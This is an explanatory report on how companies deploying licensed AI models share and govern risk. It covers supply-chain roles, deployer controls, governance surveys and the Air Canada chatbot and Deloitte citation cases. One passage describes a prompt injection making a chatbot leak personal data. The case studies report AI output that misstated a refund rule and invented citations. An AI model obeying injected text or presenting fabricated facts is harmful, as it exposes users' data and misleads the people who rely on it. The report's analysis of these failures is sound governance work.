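# How companies that deploy AI models built by others govern their risks

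## Who deploys licensed AI models and what they can control

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. An airline, a bank or a recruitment firm licenses a model from one of the few companies that train them, reaches it over the internet, and uses it to deal with customers or applicants. The model is usually a large language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and operate other programs. When that software gives a customer false information or deletes the wrong file, the company using it has to deal with the failure, even though it made only part of the system. Its ability to reduce the risk depends on what it can see and change in the system, and its effort to do so depends partly on who pays for the damage.

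Engine, an online travel company for businesses and groups, is an ordinary example. Its customer service chatbot, Eva, can reschedule a flight or cancel a few rooms from a large hotel reservation. According to Salesforce's *Engine Powers Seamless Travel Experiences with Agentforce and Slack* (2026), Engine handles more than 800,000 support cases a year, and Eva closes half of the chat cases with no human involved. Engine's programmers were able to get a first version running in 12 days because other companies had already built most of it.

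The developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available to others. Salesforce, which sells the software behind Eva, does not name the model that Engine uses, but one standard option in Salesforce's *Supported Models* is Claude Sonnet 4, developed by Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the cloud host, which runs that model on its own computers through its Amazon Bedrock service. Salesforce is the integrator, which builds a product, Agentforce, by adding instructions, data, tools and safeguards to licensed models. Engine is the deployer, the organisation that did not train the model but uses the AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. Salesforce is also Engine's vendor, the company that sells the deployer the AI product. If a deployer buys directly from Anthropic, its vendor is the developer. Consultancies may also help, and Salesforce credits Astound Digital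 with part of the work on Eva.

A traveller's request to cancel a room passes through all of these layers. The steps appear in Salesforce's *Engine resolves 50% of chat requests with agentic service*. Software retrieves the customer's profile and bookings, with relevant entries from more than 10 million rows of hotel data, and establishes what this customer may do. A model on Bedrock generates the response. Agentforce then sends the cancellation to Engine's booking system and logs the change. If the request is complicated, such as moving a large group to other hotels, the system opens a case for a member of staff and attaches the conversation. Eva is therefore an agent in the technical sense, an AI system that takes actions through software tools. (In law an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, which is a different idea.)

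### One company, several roles

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that many organisations hold several roles in the chain at once. It maps the ties among about 9,700 organisations, extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot, ChatGPT. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) contrasts ChatGPT with Copilot, which Microsoft built on OpenAI's model. Unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, Microsoft may lack full information about the model inside its own product.

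An integrator can also supply many deployers. The software company Intercom sells a support agent called Fin, which runs on Claude. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* puts Intercom's customer base at over 25,000 companies. A faulty instruction written by Intercom could reach thousands of deployers at once.

The terminology is also unsettled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company in the middle, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation that puts the system to use. A proposed US federal contract clause, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), divides the chain into developer, system operator, integrator and service provider.

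A company that deploys an AI system can become its "provider" under the AI Act, depending on what it does with the system. The Act puts heavy duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and writes a template prompt for ranking CVs. The company becomes a provider even though nobody has altered the model. If the same company gives the chat system to all its staff, and people in the HR department start using it to summarise CVs, it is much less clear whether the company has become a provider.

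The original supplier must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what the contract forbids customers to do, might be enough to exempt it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. The AI Act does not address who is responsible for the altered model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission has filled the gap with non-binding guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of the altered model only if its fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Hardly any deployer will come near that. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's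 behaviour has changed. *Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists narrow fine-tuning, tools and elaborate prompts among the additions that take few resources but can raise a model's capabilities after the developer has finished with it.

### What each party can see and change

The table shows the usual division in an arrangement like Engine's, with a cloud host and a separate integrator, though individual contracts will differ. It draws on Salesforce's documentation, the cloud host's terms in AWS's *Data retention*, and the duties that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, assigns in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

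| | Developer | Cloud host | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sees and controls it | Runs the finished model; may offer fine-tuning | Reads the developer's documentation; chooses models | Sees what the vendor passes on; may choose among models |
| System instructions | Can shape how the model follows them; rarely sees those that others add | Carries them to the model | Writes the product's instructions | Adds its own; often cannot see the integrator's |
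| Connected data | Sees none | Stores what customers place there | Builds the connections | Chooses and classifies the data |
| Permissions | Has no part in them | Supplies access-control tools | Builds the tools and the authorisation checks | Grants credentials and sets limits |
| Logs | Receives no conversations from Bedrock | Keeps conversations for some models | Builds the logging | Reads records and dashboards |
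| Human review | Can require the host to check for abuse | Checks for abuse where the developer requires it | Builds the hand-off to staff | Decides which actions need approval and supplies the people |
| Switching off | Can retire a model for everyone | Can suspend a customer's access | Can withdraw the product or substitute another model | Can turn off the chatbot or revoke its credentials |

The developer of a model licensed through a cloud host may not see the conversations people have with it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from the newest Claude models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2) for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. AWS does not pass the conversations on to Anthropic. For most other models on Bedrock, the developer requires no such review. If a travel chatbot misstates a refund rule, the deployer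 has a record and the host may have one too, but the developer, which could retrain the model, learns of the error only if somebody reports it. The host's reviewers look for abuse, which does not include bad refund advice. A developer that sells access directly is its own host, and what it sees depends on that contract. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for whatever the model generates. The customer is whoever holds the AWS account, which may be the integrator.

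Other facts are available only to the deployer. Anthropic cannot know that a hotel table is out of date, that somebody gave the chatbot credentials to cancel any booking instead of only the customer's own, or that the person typing is stranded at an airport. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work for a developer, concede that developers try to anticipate what others will add to their models but cannot predict every use.

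The deployer, in turn, does not see the training data or the developer's internal tests. According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models a description of the data's type, origin and curation, while the fuller technical file goes to the EU's AI Office on request. The deployer also does not control when the model changes. Agentforce defaults to a "managed mix" of models that Salesforce selects, and Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement after a model's shutdown date. Customers get notice of the date and advice to test the replacement, but they cannot know beforehand which of their cases will come out differently. Schnurr describes a hiring system whose vendor swaps in a newer model, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions even though the employer has changed nothing.

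Some failures do not belong to any single layer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the general case, in which each party sees and controls only the components it manages, while the outputs of one component feed into the next. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same problem with system instructions. If a model starts to treat some demographic group worse, an organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, those another company added earlier, or the combination.

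CoSAI assigns exactly one accountable party to each component. In its worked example, an attacker feeds a chatbot text that overrides its instructions (a prompt injection), and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The developer answers for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The cloud host answers for keeping its customers' systems apart. The company that built the application answers for input checks and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer answers for having classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared a response. This division of responsibility helps identify which control failed. It works less well where, as Reed and colleagues argue, the risk comes from the interaction of technologies that were each acceptable alone, and it does not settle who compensates the people whose data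 leaked.

### The deployer's controls

Within these limits a deployer can still do a good deal. Its main controls run from finding the risks to stopping the system:

- An inventory of uses is a register of every AI tool in the organisation, with its purpose and owner, including shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval.
- Risk tiering sorts those uses by the harm a failure could do, so that a chatbot able to cancel bookings gets more scrutiny than one that drafts advertisements.
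- Vendor due diligence means asking the seller, before signing, about test results, known weaknesses, data handling and notice of model changes.
- Validation tests whether the model works for the deployer's own purpose, data and population, for instance by running last year's cancellation requests through the chatbot and comparing the results with what staff did.
- Access limits restrict the data and tools within the system's reach, so that a wrong output can do no more damage than its credentials allow.
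- Human approval holds back chosen actions, such as refunds above a set sum, until an employee accepts them.
- Monitoring tracks errors, complaints and unusual actions after launch, so that staff notice when performance falls.
- Incident response is a plan that settles in advance who investigates, who contains the damage and who informs customers and the vendor.
- Shutdown is a rehearsed way to turn the system off and hand its work back to people.

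These controls differ in how much they depend on the vendor. Access limits and shutdown work even if nobody understands why the model failed. Validation holds only until the model changes. Due diligence depends on bargaining power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that large business customers can influence model providers, but a small travel agency probably has to take the standard terms. Human approval weakens with habit, and Reed and colleagues warn that people come to rubber-stamp what the software suggests. Monitoring can also measure the wrong thing. The measures on Engine's dashboards include how many requests never reach staff and how satisfied customers are. A polite, confident, wrong answer about a refund might improve both figures.

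### Who pays when a control fails

Suppose a travel company's chatbot cancels a group's hotel rooms by mistake because the integrator switched on a new model without testing it. Rebooking costs $60,000, which the travel company reimburses and then tries to recover from the integrator. Their contract contains a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. If the cap is a year's fees and those are $20,000, the travel company bears at least $40,000 of the loss. The contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from a specified kind of claim, but an indemnity against copyright suits would not cover the cancelled rooms.

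Outside the contract, general law determines liability. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a legal agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on foreseeability and precautions. Foreseeability is hard to settle when one company knows the model's weaknesses and another knows how customers use it, because each can say, perhaps truthfully, that it could not have foreseen the result. Strict liability avoids this dispute, but if it falls on the deployer alone, the deployer pays for defects it had no means of finding.

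People outside the contract between vendor and deployer, such as travellers, patients and job applicants, are in the hardest position. When they suffer harm, known as third-party harm, they have not agreed to the liability cap, but they know the least about what happened. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), even job applicants who know that AI screened them do not learn which factors it extracted or what score they needed, and each company in the chain can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates.

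For any such harm, the question is whether the party that could have prevented it paid for it. In the case of the cancelled rooms, the integrator, which skipped the test, pays at most a third of the bill.

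## What deploying companies say they do about AI risk

Most of the cross-industry evidence on how companies govern the AI they deploy comes from surveys in which managers describe their own organisations. Nearly all large companies report having a written AI policy. Far fewer say they can find every AI system they are running or stop one quickly, and many admit to skipping their own rules when a deployment is urgent.

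Eight surveys supply most of the figures. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) report the consultancies' own surveys. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, published *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). IBM sponsored two surveys. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes the one with the research firm Oxford Economics, and Gibson's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) summarises the one in Europe and the Middle East. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a US poll in September and a global survey in December, and EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers the global one. Pogorelec's *87% say their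 AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports the results of a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Sponsor's related business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders, director level and above, in 24 countries | Asked August–September 2025 | Consulting, including on AI agents |
| McKinsey | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Asked December 2025–January 2026 | Consulting |
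| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology professionals | Published March and May 2026 | Courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk |
| IBM with Oxford Economics, in EconoTimes | 1,667 heads of AI and equivalents in 33 geographies | Asked April–June 2026 | AI and governance software |
| IBM in Europe and the Middle East, in Gibson | More than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries | Reported October 2026 | AI and governance software |
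| EY, US poll | 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Published September 2026 | Assurance and consulting |
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Reported November 2026 | No sponsor named; the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy, comments on the results |
| EY with Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Published December 2026 | Assurance and consulting |

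### Written policies and their enforcement

In EY's US poll, 98% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% said it had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). Among the companies using AI agents, 49% had not tailored their governance framework to agents.

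Fewer of ISACA's respondents than EY's reported having a policy. Only 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive one, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. Part of the gap comes from differences in the question, since counting limited policies brings ISACA's figure to 68%. Company size probably explains much of the rest, because a public company with a billion dollars in revenue has lawyers to write policies.

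Enforcement is easiest to see for disclosure of AI use, because ISACA asked about the rule and its enforcement in one question. The rule is to tell others when AI created, or substantially helped to create, a piece of work. In ISACA (2026), an advance look at the same poll, 18% of respondents said their organisation required disclosure and enforced the requirement, 20% said it required disclosure but did not enforce it consistently, and 32% said it had no requirement. So slightly more than half of the respondents whose organisation had a rule said it was not enforced consistently.

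The heads of AI surveyed by IBM reported a smaller gap between rule and practice: 73% said their organisations had identified the decisions that need human oversight, and 61% said they had set out decision rights over AI clearly and applied them consistently. In IBM's other survey, 56% of executives said that when deployment moves faster than governance, they go ahead within agreed risk limits, while about a third said they wait until their governance is ready. Eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations cited a change in policy or framework as a response.

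### Inventories and owners

Companies cannot test or switch off AI systems they do not know about, so most other controls depend on the inventory. In EY's US poll, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and 70% said that business teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 25% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported having lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. The three surveys asked different questions, but their results all suggest that inventories are incomplete.

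Responsibility for AI risk looks well settled at board level but not below it. A board can be responsible for AI in general while nobody under it has the job of fixing a particular chatbot. In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked which role answers for harm done by an agent, the most common choice was the chief information or technology officer, chosen by only 17%. The professionals ISACA surveyed were similarly divided. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

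Companies' public disclosures offer a partial check on these answers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, EY found that 48% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed AI as a focus of board oversight, up from 16% in its 2024 review. Four in ten had assigned AI to at least one board committee. These figures are well below IBM's 98%, although the companies and dates differ and a board may oversee AI without disclosing it.

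McKinsey scores organisations on a four-level scale of maturity in what it calls responsible AI, and the average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. Organisations with a clear owner, such as a dedicated AI governance role or an internal audit team, averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without one. But governance is one of the five dimensions in the score, so naming an owner may raise the score directly, whether or not it prevents failures.

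### Testing, monitoring and stopping

Tests before launch miss many failures. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of readers of the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey did not count the failures that tests prevented, so it does not show how much testing helps.

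Formal assurance reviews, in which a separate team examines a deployment, look more productive in EY's US poll. Of the organisations that used them, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY has an interest in that result because it sells assurance, but people can at least observe when a review finds a problem and stops a launch. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior business leaders, 78% of whom lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

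The most quoted figure on monitoring comes from a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of respondents reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. In a later article, Deloitte says the others lack safeguards such as clear limits on which decisions an agent can make alone, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and an audit trail of the agent's actions. A respondent with only one of these three could still reasonably call its model mature.

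EY's December survey asked about more concrete capabilities, and the share was even lower. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), only 6% of respondents had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents, while 52% had real-time oversight of most or all agents. In the same survey, 41% said their organisation let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% said it let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% said it let them sign and execute contracts.

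Among organisations in EY's survey that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, against 62% of the rest. The first group is small, because only about 105 of the 1,754 respondents (6%) had all the controls, and companies that monitor their agents well may be better run in other ways. A more serious problem is that a company can only count the errors it notices, so one with poor monitoring can sincerely report that it stopped them all.

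In ISACA's poll, only 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said that people intervene only when something alerts them. A further 20% did not know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions.

Senior leaders appear more confident than ISACA's professionals that they could stop an AI system quickly. In EY's December survey, 65% of senior leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Of the professionals ISACA polled, only 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% did not know. In the same poll, 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Some of the difference may arise because halting one agent is easier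 than halting a system that other software relies on. But ISACA polled the kind of people who would have to do it, and a shutdown procedure is unlikely to work during an incident if security staff don't know it exists.

### Did companies lose trust in agents during 2026?

VentureBeat asks its readers whether they let AI agents put code or system changes into live use after only automated tests, with no human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

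This would be a remarkable change of mind in one month. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. If July's group was about the same size, a 19-point drop is more than chance would usually produce between two random samples. But these were separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members. Plumb points out that 53% of the August group had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. That difference cannot explain the drop, because the figure fell even further among the final decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%.

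In the same surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies do not usually adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways that VentureBeat did not measure, and comparing them does not establish a trend.

The August answers are still a useful snapshot of a small group. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards allowing them. A study of 500 enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and HfS Research found similar caution. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that almost 60% of them used their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks, and that 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive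 data.

The Vanson Bourne results seem to show companies giving AI more autonomy. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% of respondents said that their teams' systems either follow set rules with nobody routinely checking, or complete a whole process without a person's approval. An automatic invoice sorter would fit that description, so these companies could still be keeping agents on simple tasks.

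### Shadow AI

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, single out one form of shadow AI (unapproved use of AI at work), in which employees use personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The employer's security software may detect little of what they share. The employer also has no contract with the vendor for those accounts, so it has no logs to consult after a leak and none of the indemnities that a business licence might include.

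One manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app." The manager said blocking access does not work and claimed to understand the security implications.

Nobody has a good measure of how common shadow AI is. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents reported unapproved tools in use, and 32% believed people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of. These are managers' beliefs about colleagues who have a reason to hide what they do, so the true figures could well be higher. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives at technology companies, which are not typical of companies in general, ran without formal approval or oversight. In the same poll, 45% of executives reported a confirmed or suspected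 leak of sensitive data in the previous 12 months, although EY's summary does not attribute the leaks to unapproved tools. ISACA found that 90% of professionals believe employees use AI, but that figure covers both approved and unapproved tools, so it is of little use for measuring shadow AI.

Lack of policy is one suggested cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* draws that link from ISACA's results. It can only be a partial explanation, because many of the large companies EY surveyed had a policy and still could not detect unauthorised agents. Another cause is that approved tools are missing or slow. Deloitte's respondents said just under 60% of workers had access to approved AI tools, so the rest have to go without or find their own.

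Bello and Hastings argue that when a company bans a practice without offering a usable alternative, people continue it in secret. That is plausible, and their review of earlier research supports it. Their numerical model adds less support than it seems to. In the model, prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. But they measure technical protection by how many of seven kinds of security tool are active, and they define the prohibition stage as having none, so the poor result for bans follows from that definition. It doesn't apply to a company that bans personal accounts and also blocks the websites.

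### The complaint that governance is too slow

Many managers say that AI governance slows their work. The governance software company OneTrust and the research firm Sapio surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers in June and July 2026, at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. EconoTimes reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year. Of the 1,667 heads of AI IBM surveyed, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

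The 96% figure includes even minor complications, since one extra form on one project in a year would count. Neither result shows whether the delayed projects were good or how many delays prevented a failure. When a company postpones a launch because of a fault found in an assurance review, the project team experiences the delay, but the customers who would have encountered the fault never hear about it.

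Slow approval can also make AI use less safe, though. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents had seen employees turn to unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not arrive quickly enough. If a review takes three months, employees can end up doing the same work through personal accounts, where nobody reviews it. Most of Vanson Bourne's respondents (87%) wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Risk tiering would help with both speed and control by keeping the long reviews for the riskiest uses.

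### How much weight the answers can bear

Reported rates of AI incidents range from about 8% to 99% because surveys count different things. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported AI-related incidents. In EY's US poll, 36% had suffered an incident with material negative effects. In IBM's Europe and Middle East survey, 80% said that an incident had reached the board or top executives. In EY's December survey, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention, but EY did not assess severity, so that figure might include both corrected typing errors and lost databases. Differences between the samples could not plausibly account for such a wide range.

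The surveys' sponsors and respondents also have opposite biases. Most of the sponsors sell advice, software, audits or training for AI governance, and alarming gaps help them sell it. Respondents often run the programmes they are describing and have reason to make them look good. An answer that embarrasses the respondent, such as admitting to a bypassed process, therefore deserves more trust than a claim to have a policy. EY (2025) tested what senior executives know by asking them to pick the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. On average, only 12% chose correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY wrote the answer key, and some of its answers may be open to dispute, but scores this low make it hard to take executives' ratings of their own readiness at face value.

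The results also depend on which companies were surveyed. Deloitte set out to study organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so its 21% is probably higher than the figure for the average company. Vanson Bourne surveyed big businesses, but mostly the smaller ones among them. Overall, 87% wanted better approval and control, made up of 90% of companies with revenue up to $5 billion and 70% of those above it, so about 85% of the sample must have had revenue up to $5 billion. Cross-industry averages also hide differences between sectors, with financial services and technology companies scoring highest in McKinsey's survey.

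A few survey findings are more credible than the rest because they recur under different sponsors and reflect poorly on the respondents. Many companies that have AI rules do not consistently follow them. A substantial share cannot see all the AI running in their own systems, and many have not decided who is responsible when it causes harm. The exact percentages are much less reliable, as is the claim that good governance pays for itself, which rests on correlations. EY found that 64% of respondents with EY's full set of controls named time or cost savings as a leading benefit of AI agents, against 39% of the others, but companies that are already good at using AI might have more money and skill to spend on controls.

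The surveys are least informative about licensed models, because questions about "AI systems" don't distinguish a bank that trained its own model from a retailer that rents one, although the retailer controls much less. IBM's survey in Europe and the Middle East is an exception. In it, 54% of respondents acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI from vendors, partners and suppliers. Only 21% continuously monitored third-party AI risk, and 13% required independent assurance or certification. Respondents also disagreed about who should be liable when an AI system causes significant harm: 20% wanted the deployer and vendor to share liability in proportion, 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist, and 14% would hold the vendor liable.

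## False output passed to customers at Air Canada and Deloitte Australia

Two disputes left enough documents to show how a particular check came to be missing and what the consequences were, which survey answers do not reveal. In the first, the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved customer the wrong refund rule. In the second, Deloitte Australia delivered a government report that cited nonexistent books and articles and included a made-up quotation from a judge.

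### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out reductions after travel.

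Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the two sides never settled.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

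- Duty of care: Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling them a service.
- A false or misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page.
- Negligence: the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that the correct rule was on the linked page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.
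- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was right, and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.
- Loss: Moffatt paid more than the bereavement fare.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages are C$20 too low because two sums in the decision are each off by C$10. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, its standard contract with passengers, but that defence failed because the airline never produced them.

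Air Canada's best-known argument, for which it gave no reason, was that it could not be liable for information from its agents (in the legal sense), servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers.

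The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and it does not bind any court. In an email exchange among private-law academics that includes Low (2024), Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. A company that submitted its contract terms as evidence might do better, although Low asked whether such terms would hold up against a consumer. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because the chatbot probably gave scripted answers. Air Canada did not describe its technology, but Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

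Air Canada did not check the chatbot's answers against its fare rules. Someone who knows the rules could check the answers to a hundred common questions in two or three days, for perhaps C$2,000, and repeat this whenever a rule changed. Air Canada offered the tribunal no evidence of such a test. Why it had none is unknown, but companies often have different teams managing the chatbot and the policy pages, with nobody responsible for keeping them consistent. If the answers were scripted, no model developer could have prevented the error.

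### The defence that the AI acted alone

California has since barred the argument that Rivers rejected. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers, integrators and deployers because it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

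The law does not impose strict liability. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and a defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude any evidence of how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). So a travel company cannot argue in a Californian court that its chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that the integrator wrote the faulty instruction.

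AB 316 has probably changed few outcomes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence the law prohibits, and the committee gave Air Canada as an example of one that tried. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so it might not cover a chatbot with purely scripted replies, as Air Canada's may have been.

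Two American rulings from May 2025 concern companies that ran chatbots on models they had developed themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court found that OpenAI had not defamed a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Its reasons included OpenAI's warnings to users about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. Neither outcome depended on treating a chatbot as responsible for its own statements, so both are consistent with *Moffatt* on that point. *Walters* suggests that warnings can protect a company, but they may help less when a customer asks about the company's own refund rules, because the customer has good reason to believe the answer.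 Neither ruling settles a deployer's liability for the output of a model it licensed.

### The invented sources in Deloitte's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software through which the government penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a book that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford but that she never wrote. It cited the book in six footnotes, each time with exact page numbers. The report also quoted a judge in *Amato v. Commonwealth*, a leading case on the government's automated debt scheme, "robodebt". Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law include a journalist's finding that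 the quotation does not appear in the court's order. The order also does not contain the paragraphs that Deloitte cited.

The department had approved one use of AI, analysing computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on its own cloud account, after Deloitte submitted a proposal listing the risks and safeguards. The errors came from a different use. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its team had used AI again for two publishing tasks at the end of the project, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations". The team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house platform, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A language model asked to complete a citation can easily supply a plausible title and page range for a work that does not exist.

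Staff may also have used a chatbot to find sources. Two web addresses in the footnotes end in repeated site names and plus signs, which look like the source labels ChatGPT attaches to its search results. Deloitte does not mention such use in its letter.

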